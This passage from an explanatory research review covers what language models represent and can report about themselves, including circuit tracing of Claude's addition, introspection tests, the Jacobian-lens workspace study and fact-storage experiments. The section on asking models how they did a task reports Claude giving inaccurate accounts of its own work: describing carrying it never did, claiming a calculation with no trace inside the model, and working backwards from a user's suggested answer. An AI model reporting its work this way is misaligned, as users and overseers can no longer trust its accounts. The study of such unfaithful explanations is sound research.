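The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appears many times in all three models' training data, so the result resembles cases in which a model states a rule but doesn't use it. It differs in that the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models had to work out which law to use before they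 could apply it. A question about Newton's law doesn't require that step.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to specific choices in how the orbit model received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The tokens for neighbouring bins are unrelated at the start of training, so the model has to learn from the data which places are close together. When Liu and colleagues used a linear fit to recover the coordinates from the original model's representations of these tokens, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A model that represents distance inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on it.

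They studied the problem further with simple waves along one line. If *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins, the error of the recovered map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins improves the map but blurs the positions, so it helps only up to a point.

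The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the model's small errors, which fed back into its next predictions and grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried.

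The model still did not learn Newton's law. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost exactly from its hidden states, but recovered the force much less clearly. The model appeared to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. When Liu and colleagues restricted how far back the model could look, the probes recovered the force more clearly than the ellipse.

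| Positions the model can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| Last 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

A little algebra shows why two positions favour the force. If *r* is now the planet's position, *a* its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to compute the bend. In this experiment the sun always has the same mass and the planet's mass does not matter, so the acceleration and the force are the same.

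The algebra is also a reason for caution about the score of 0.999. The formula can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. An accurate model contains all three, two as inputs and one as its prediction, so a linear probe could come close to the force by combining them. The probe could therefore succeed whether the model computes the force or gets the next position in some other way.

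Liu and colleagues have a good explanation for why the original model lacked an accurate spatial map, and they show that a plain transformer can represent the force when its inputs suit the problem. But they have not shown that the transformer would pass the original test. They used linear probes to read the force from hidden states, whereas Vafa and colleagues required their model to apply the force to new tasks after fine-tuning. Applying the inductive bias probe to the two-position model would make the results comparable.

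The model that saw 100 positions also predicted the distant future better than the one that saw two, because fitting a whole curve averages out small errors. Kepler's method is therefore better for the training task on these data. Both groups left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and nothing in the training sequences could favour Newton's method over Kepler's. If large planets noticeably disturbed each other's orbits, learning about forces would help a model, because continuing an ellipse would predict the wrong positions.

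## Asking models how they did a task

Unlike the orbit model, a chat model can answer questions about how it did a task. After it adds two numbers, researchers can ask for its method and sometimes compare the answer with the calculation inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

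### Two paths to 95

Claude can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. The table describes what the model's components respond to at each stage.

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
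| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The estimate of 92 is slightly off, but 95 is the closest number to it that ends in 5, so the two results together give the right answer. Neither path has to carry a 1, because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described using the method people learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about adding 6 and 9. But Lindsey and colleagues found no step in which it carries a 1 or adds up the tens. They also traced the sum in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same components, so Claude had not switched to the school method there.

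Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its actual method comes from training. Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 correctly describes how people add them. By the information criterion, explaining the sum and computing it use different knowledge.

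Claude sometimes describes its work accurately. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, researchers found components for the square root of 64, which matched the steps Claude wrote down. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

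### How researchers traced the circuit

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. To see what a feature does when the model adds numbers, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

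The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

One of these tests used a citation of a 1995 article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active just before Claude predicted the year. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to work out the last digit, even in text that never mentions addition.

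The method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours.

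The graph misses part of the computation, and that part could contain another path that carries a 1. The evidence for the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that Claude never carries a 1. Even if Claude does carry a 1, its account would be seriously incomplete because it leaves out the estimate. This is also only one explanation of one sum, so it does not show how often models misdescribe their methods.

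### Learning an artificial language

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) is the closest replication of the human experiments on implicit learning. Ma and Xu adapted three artificial-language experiments, in the tradition of Reber's letter strings, for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, and then Ma and Xu asked them about the rules.

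In one experiment, learners were given nine invented nouns with their plurals. Some took the regular ending "-ka", as in "mawg" and "mawgka", while each of the others had its own ending. The learners then formed the plurals of six new nouns. The table shows how often they used "-ka", in per cent. The results for people come from the original study.

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
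|---|---|---|
| Share of "-ka" among the plurals in the examples | 75.5 | 59.2 |
| Adults | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| Children | 91.7 | 16.9 |
| o3-mini | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 5.0 |

Adults and o3-mini used the ending "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it. Children treated it as a rule when most nouns took it and largely dropped it when most did not. GPT-4o's use of "-ka" also depended strongly on the number of regular nouns, but it used the ending less than adults or children did.

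When Ma and Xu asked the models how they had chosen the endings, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular one in 10 of 15 runs with five regular nouns and in 7 of 15 with three. With three regular nouns, o3-mini also tended to use "-ka" more in the runs where it could name it (correlation of 0.66). GPT-4o reported a regular pattern in only 6 of the runs with five regular nouns and 2 of those with three, and it never identified the ending correctly.

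GPT-4o put "-ka" on 41.7% of the new nouns in one condition but was scored as unable to name it as the regular ending. This apparent dissociation may partly reflect the scoring, because some runs named both "-ka" and "-po" as regular and got no credit for naming "-ka". Shanks and St. John objected to the same all-or-nothing scoring in studies of people.

Another experiment used a small grammar. Every sentence had two phrases, each a short marker followed by a content word. Each marker went with only one group of content words. If "alt" goes with "deech" and "erd" with "hift", then "alt deech erd hift" is correct and "alt hift erd deech" is not. After 24 correct examples, learners judged 96 new items. People almost never made mistakes about word order but struggled to learn which marker belonged with which words.

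Neither model accepted any incorrect sentence. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. When questioned afterwards, GPT-4o could tell markers from content words in every run but could never say which went together, and it could repair only the simpler errors. Ma and Xu see these answers as matching its judgements, but the figures suggest a gap between the two. A model that accepts 60% of correct sentences and no wrongly paired ones must be distinguishing them somehow, perhaps by comparing them with the examples, even though it cannot state or repair the pairings.

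The reasoning model, o3-mini, showed the opposite gap. It could correct almost all the faulty sentences by referring to the examples, but it had labelled nearly all the correct sentences as wrong. In many runs, it explained that it had accepted only sentences that matched an example, which fits its judgements. So o3-mini described its method more accurately than Claude described how it added numbers. Its judgements may also reflect a threshold set too high, as with the model that answered YES to every logic question, but testing this would require its raw scores.

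In the last experiment, learners judged strings of letters such as "X X V J" and received feedback after each answer. People saw 480 strings and the models saw 120. Both improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars. They also answered seven questions about the rules better for the simpler grammar, so to that extent their stated knowledge matched their performance.

This is the only one of the three experiments for which Ma and Xu report what people could say about the rules. People's scores are still hard to compare with the models', because people chose from a list of answers and the models had to write their own, which is the harder test by the sensitivity criterion. Ma and Xu also did not look for treatments that affect saying and doing differently, as practice and instruction did in Berry and Broadbent's work. Their results show that agreement between what models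 say and what they do varies with the model and the task, but give little reason to think that models have a separate implicit system.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

The artificial languages test what a model can say about rules in its prompt. Questions about the model itself raise a further problem, because a model can answer them correctly without introspecting. It may predict that it will reply cautiously because it has read that chatbots are cautious. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can report something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not.

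Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model had to say whether its answer to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first from examples of its behaviour, but the first model predicted itself better than the second did. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly. The method did not work on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in training.

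Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reached the opposite result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where direct measurement shows what a model's own probabilities are. If a model can consult these probabilities when it answers a question, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow the probabilities of a near-twin, a different model with almost the same knowledge. In simplified form:

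Self-access = r(A's answers, A's probabilities) − r(A's answers, B's probabilities)

Suppose A is the model under test and B is its near-twin. Across test items, A's answers have a correlation of 0.6 with its own probabilities. If their correlation with B's probabilities is also 0.6, they aren't evidence of introspection, because they could come from general knowledge of English that both models share. If the correlation with B's probabilities were only 0.4, that would be evidence of privileged access.

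The models did well on the tasks both when they answered questions and when the researchers compared probabilities, but Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. High accuracy on questions about grammar therefore does not prove that a model is reporting on its own internal state.

The two results may both be right. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without such training. The choice of comparison model also matters. A model may predict itself better than a rather different model can simply because it processes the prompt in its own way, and comparing it with a near-twin removes much of this advantage. However, general knowledge about chatbots does not easily explain why the predictions changed when the behaviour did. Binder and colleagues' results support at most a narrow ability to predict simple choices,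 which training can bring out.

### Finding states that a model could put into words

Researchers can also test self-knowledge by changing a model's hidden state and asking the model about the change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) did this as part of a wider study of which internal states a model can report. It mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

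Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a hidden state tends to make a model say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers computed how a small change to the hidden state *h* at one layer affects the final hidden state, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 texts:

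J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model uses a table *W* to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, applying the same table to *J h* gives the scores *W J h*.

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1). On average, raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 2 and the score for "web" by 0.5. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score for "web" by 1 and doesn't change the score for "spider". The scores are then 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 for "spider" and 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 for "web". The lens ranks "spider" first, even if the model is about to output a different word.

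The average is important because a single text would mix a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that text. Unlike the linear probes in earlier experiments, the lens does not require anyone to choose a property in advance or supply labelled examples, and it starts from a causal effect on the output.

Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, (2, 0) for "spider" in the example. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. Typically about 25 directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The directions carry recognisable content only from a little over a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly reflect the next word.

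### Report, control and reasoning

To test report, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and Claude said soccer. They then exchanged the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the hidden state. If *v* is a word's direction and *c* is how much of it the hidden state contains, the new state is

h′ = h + (c_soccer − c_rugby)(v_rugby − v_soccer)

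and everything else stays the same. Claude now said rugby. Across fourteen categories, exchanges of this kind put the new word among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

The lens picks out directions because they affect what the model says, so exchanging them was bound to work to some extent. A more demanding test started from representations found without the lens. The researchers took Claude's average hidden state when someone asked about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside the J-space held only 6% to 7% of the variation. Exchanging it worked in 59% of trials, while exchanging the rest equally strongly worked in 5%. This comparison still somewhat favours the J-space, because the split relies on directions chosen for their effect on words.

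In a test of introspection, the researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its hidden states and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" to those states while Claude read the question, Claude reported lightning. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the change did more than make the word likelier everywhere. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best pass on J-space content lowered the rate of such reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's most probable next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Switching off random heads did not reduce the reports, and changed the most probable next word at 2% of positions.

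This is better evidence of access than a plausible self-description, because the researchers chose the planted thought and Claude's answer depended on it. It does not settle the dispute with Song and colleagues, who studied a model's ordinary probabilities. A model may be able to report a strong artificial signal without having access to everything that shapes its predictions.

The researchers also tested whether Claude can control these contents. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "orange" in the middle of the copied word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" later. Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to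 focus on the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

The experiments on reasoning are more informative because the lens's design does not guarantee that it will detect unspoken steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must infer "spider", which the prompt never mentions. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one hidden step, swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet and Opus and 54% on Haiku.

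Exchanging "spider" for "ant" worked at earlier layers than exchanging "8" for "6", by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude represents the animal before it computes the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", so that the exchange simply swapped the answers, both exchanges should have worked at the same layers.

Making the same swap, "France" for "China", also changed Claude's answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, swaps like this produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them don't line up with the words for them.

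### What still works after disruption

Two experiments directly compare what a model says with what it does. In one, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. The table shows the effect on four tasks.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
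| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The word for the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but Claude depended on that word only to name the language and to answer questions based on it. A single change therefore altered what Claude said about the language without affecting its use of the language.

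In the other experiment, Claude read text with lines of similar length. When it continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where Claude broke lines.

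That last result is weaker than it looks, because the forties may not have been in the J-space while Claude continued the text. In that case the exchange had almost nothing to replace, and we would expect the line breaks to stay the same. The language experiment avoids this problem, but both experiments supply only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a change outside the J-space that moves the line breaks without changing the reported length.

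Gurnee and colleagues then disrupted the J-space as a whole. At each position they removed the ten most active directions, sparing those for words the model was about to say. They did this across bands of layers of different widths. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step, such as the one about the spider, fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

Even after this, Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, copy the answer to a question out of a text, tell positive from negative reviews and judge whether sentences were grammatical. It was much worse than the undamaged Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less if it wrote out its steps, perhaps because the written steps then contained results that it would otherwise have kept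 in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as requiring flexible thought. The results also fit a simpler division, since most of the surviving tasks require the model to choose an answer or copy a phrase, and most of the impaired ones require it to produce its own answer. The disruption impaired Claude on trivia questions, for example, when it had to supply the answer, although recalling one fact seems no less automatic than answering a multiple-choice question. If "automatic" only means that a task survives the disruption, the term does not explain why it survives. The researchers accept that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

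Grammar judgements are explicit questions about language, like the tests earlier in the report, and their survival shows that an explicit test need not depend on the J-space. Whether a task depends on the J-space is therefore a different question from whether it is an explicit test or an ordinary task.

### The outside commentary

The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of the human brain. In this theory, people can report information and reason with it once the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited two of the theory's main developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They discussed drafts with the researchers and proposed some of the tests, so their commentary is informed but not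 fully independent.

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it provides a version of their theory that spells out a mechanism and can be tested. They are also struck that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it, and that the researchers could exchange its contents, an experiment that neuroscientists can only dream of. But they had reservations:

- **Entry.** In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the first draft did not show this for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed this result but still want to see entry of this kind demonstrated fully.
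- **Capacity.** People can hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25. But several active words may belong to one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present across the relevant layers at any time, and one or two in any single layer. It is still unclear whether these limits resemble human ones.
- **Structure.** The theory predicts special neurons for the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. The brain also keeps information active through loops, while a language model passes it through each layer once per token. The researchers and their commentators both point out that many layers, and the model's ability to reread its own text, may partly make up for this.

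One test complicates the link between the J-space and report. Claude read a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say the word in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made Claude say "France" about five times as often when it had to name a different one. The earlier representation therefore seems to help with control more than with report.

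In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. This makes it unlikely that the main result is peculiar to Claude. Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the finer claims about its structure, which may have other explanations or not hold for other models. He also expects the lens to miss important contents and produce false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that it misses some concepts because it can only find those whose name is a single token.

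Dehaene and Naccache compare Claude's false account of its addition to the way people explain their own behaviour. People can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well, but often invent reasons for quick judgements. The J-space may have a similar limit, though Dehaene and Naccache say the evidence is still thin. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, so the result of each step was in a form the model could report, but the way it computed that result may not have been.

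A direct test would be to check the J-space for "near 92" and "ends in 5" while Claude explains how it added 36 and 59. This would show whether Claude lacks the information for a true account at that moment, or has it and recites the school method anyway. The lens may be a poor tool for this, since swaps of numbers were the least reliable, and neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" is a single token.

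## Whether different tasks draw on the same stored knowledge

A database uses the same record for every task that involves a given fact. For example, it can use the entry linking France to Paris to complete "The capital of France is", to answer an open question about the capital, and to check whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) call this property task-invariance and argue that language models lack it.

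A language model stores facts in its weights rather than as separate records, and learning a fact from one kind of sentence may change the weights in a way that helps only with similar sentences. When a model answers one question about a fact but fails another, one main explanation is divided storage, in which different weights hold the fact for different kinds of question and the model never learned it for the kind it fails. The other is failed access, in which the model stores the fact once but does not retrieve it for some questions.

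### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known case is the failure to reverse a fact, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2023. Models that could name a celebrity's parent could not name the celebrity when given the parent. A model may also know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band played its first gig there.

Such failures are hard to interpret in models trained on ordinary web text, because nobody knows how many different ways that text states a given fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on biographies of invented people. They trained the models first on everyone's biography, then on questions and answers about some of the people. They tested the models with the same types of question about the rest, whose facts the models had seen only in the biographies.

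| Type of question | Example | Result without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | When was Anya born? | Mostly succeeds, but may fail if asked for the year alone |
| Classification | Was Anya born in an even month? | Fails, even if the model can give everyone's birth month |
| Comparison | Is Anya's university better than Sabrina's? | Close to guessing for a ranking of 100 items, after 2.5 million practice questions |
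| Inverse search | Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton? | Almost 0% |

Writing out the steps solved much of the problem with classification and comparison. A model that first wrote "October" could then say that the month was even-numbered. But training with written steps did not help when the model later had to answer directly. Inverse search failed with every prompt and training method unless the training text already stated the facts in reverse order.

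GPT-4 showed similar gaps with real people. It gave the right birthday for 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but was right only 50.7% of the time about whether they were born in an even month. It could tell whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing the sum down, so its difficulty arose when it had to recall the number from memory. Given the birthday, city and occupation, it could name only 42% of the celebrities.

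Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that these weaknesses are inherent to language models goes too far for questions that combine facts, since Claude could answer the question about the legs of a web-spinning animal without writing "spider". But their experiments do show that a model can store a fact perfectly in one form and still fail at some uses of it. In an earlier study, they found that even simple retrieval could fail unless the training text described each person in several ways.

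### Empty shelves and lost keys

Researchers can't control what commercial models are trained on, but they can test the same fact in several ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't retrieve (lost keys).

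One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers show it the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and have it continue. In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. They collect eight responses to each and calculate

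g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

The model passes if *g* is above 0.5, and the fact counts as encoded if it passes either version.

A fact counts as known only if the model also answers four more questions correctly without the passage. Two are direct, such as who the bassist was, and two are reverse, such as which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The researchers ask these four questions both with and without thinking (written reasoning). They test encoding only without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out a fact it has not stored.

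The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models. It leaves out the facts, at most 1%, that a model knew with thinking despite failing both encoding tests.

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
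| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, that share fell to 11% to 12%. In the Gemma family, the larger model had far fewer unencoded facts than the smallest one, but more facts that it had encoded and failed to recall.

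Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

Thinking helped most with facts the models had encoded. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. They also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, which more varied guessing alone would not explain. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models find what they have stored. They suggest that the right context might also bring out facts that earlier probing studies could detect only inside a model.

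### What the encoding test assumes

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four, which is a much stricter standard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would seem to encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, even though all the questions are equally hard for it. The gap between popular and obscure facts could grow in the same way. Pass rates on single questions of 96% for popular facts and 89% for obscure ones would become 85% and 63% when the model has to pass all four, almost exactly what Gemini 3 Pro scored.

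These calculations exaggerate the effect, because questions about the same fact tend to succeed or fail together. The asymmetry is deliberate, since one success is enough to show that a model stored a fact, while reliable knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. But the difference between 98% and 72% does not measure how much harder it is to recall a fact than to encode it. A fairer comparison would be between facts that pass both encoding tests and facts that pass both direct questions.

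Calderon and colleagues also assume that completing a passage and answering questions draw on the same stored knowledge. A model could complete a passage because it remembers the wording, without having learned the fact in a form that helps it answer questions. They would count this as a lost key, meaning that the model has stored the fact but can't recall it. If models store knowledge separately for different tasks, however, it would be an empty shelf, because the knowledge needed for the questions was never stored. The passage may also reveal the answer. The researchers removed facts that seemed easy to guess, but a hundred words about a band still narrow down who its bassist might be. Testing models on passages about events after their training would show how often they can complete a passage from context alone.

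The evidence on reversed facts has a similar weakness. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage for reversed facts disappeared in all 13 models. Summarizing *Empty shelves or lost keys?* for Google, Calderon and Yona (2026) infer that the reversal curse "is a recall problem". But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk club includes Oasis among the answers, so a model that knows only where Oasis played first can check each band in turn, using the fact in its original direction. Thinking could help in the same way if the model lists bands from Manchester and checks them. Neither result shows that the model has stored a link from the club to the band, and both encoding tests cover only the original direction.

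### Learning a fact for one format at a time

Elhelo and colleagues looked directly for divided storage, first by tracking when a model learns each fact. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, from early in training to the final model, on 230 facts such as capitals and the locations of landmarks. Each fact appeared in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice, and true-or-false judgments.

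If all formats share one record, a fact the model can recall in one of them should be available in every other format it has mastered. Let E(f, t) be the training step at which the model first reliably recalls fact *f* in format *t*, and E(t) the step at which it first recalls at least a quarter of the facts in that format. Then

E(f, t) ≤ max( earliest E(f, t′) for any other format t′, E(t) )

Suppose the model can name the capital of France when asked an open question from step 90,000, and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

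The fact did not appear by the expected step in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% of cases for a model with 32 billion weights. Facts that the model could already produce usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only pick out or judge. When the new format was anything other than true-or-false statements, the rates were 40% to 90% for facts it could produce and 3% to 42% for the others.

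A difference in difficulty between the formats could produce much of this seemingly strong evidence against a shared record. Suppose each fact has a single strength, and completing a sentence takes more strength than choosing from a list. The model counts as competent at completing sentences once a quarter of the facts are strong enough for that. According to the inequality, a fact that is only strong enough for choosing from a list should then be available in both formats, but the model can't use it to complete a sentence. Differences in difficulty would also explain why facts carry over better from harder formats to easier ones.

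Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. It isn't, and in the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation. However, a shared record does not have to follow this formula, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and an easier format can do little for a fact the model already recalls perfectly. Stronger evidence against a shared record would be a reversal that a single strength for each fact could not easily produce, such as the capital of France appearing before that of Japan in one format and after it in another.

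### Components for one fact and one format

The second experiment searched inside finished models for attention heads and neurons that support one fact in one format. For each such pair, a program learned which components to select, guided by four requirements:

- Switching the components off should remove the right answer.
- If a placeholder such as "xx" replaces "France" in the question, restoring the components' activity from the original question should bring "Paris" back.
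- Neither change should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.
- The selection should be as small as possible.

The researchers then tested the selected components on new wordings. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off a fact's components for one format lowered accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other facts or in other formats fell by at most 8%. Restoring the components' activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Results were similar in three other models, though the separation was less clear for formats that require choosing or judging an answer.

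A general pathway for open questions can't explain this, because damage to it would also have affected other facts. But the components might connect a shared record of the fact to one format rather than hold a separate copy of it. The search penalises any component that several formats need, so it would tend to miss a shared record even if it existed. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other weights may contribute to each answer, and they leave open how many sets of components support a fact within a single format. If the method found equally separate sets for two wordings of the same open question, the separation would have little to do with formats.

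The researchers used the same components to study written reasoning, or chain of thought. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off a format's own components for facts about landmarks reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it used chain of thought. They then switched off another format's components, choosing the most damaging format for each fact. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with chain of thought fell by 11% to 31%.

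Written reasoning therefore seems to use components tied to other formats. For example, a model judging a statement about Paris may first write "The capital of France is Paris", which is much like completing a sentence. Some of the larger drop may instead occur because a longer answer gives the damage more chances to cause a mistake.

### Memorised facts that a model can't combine

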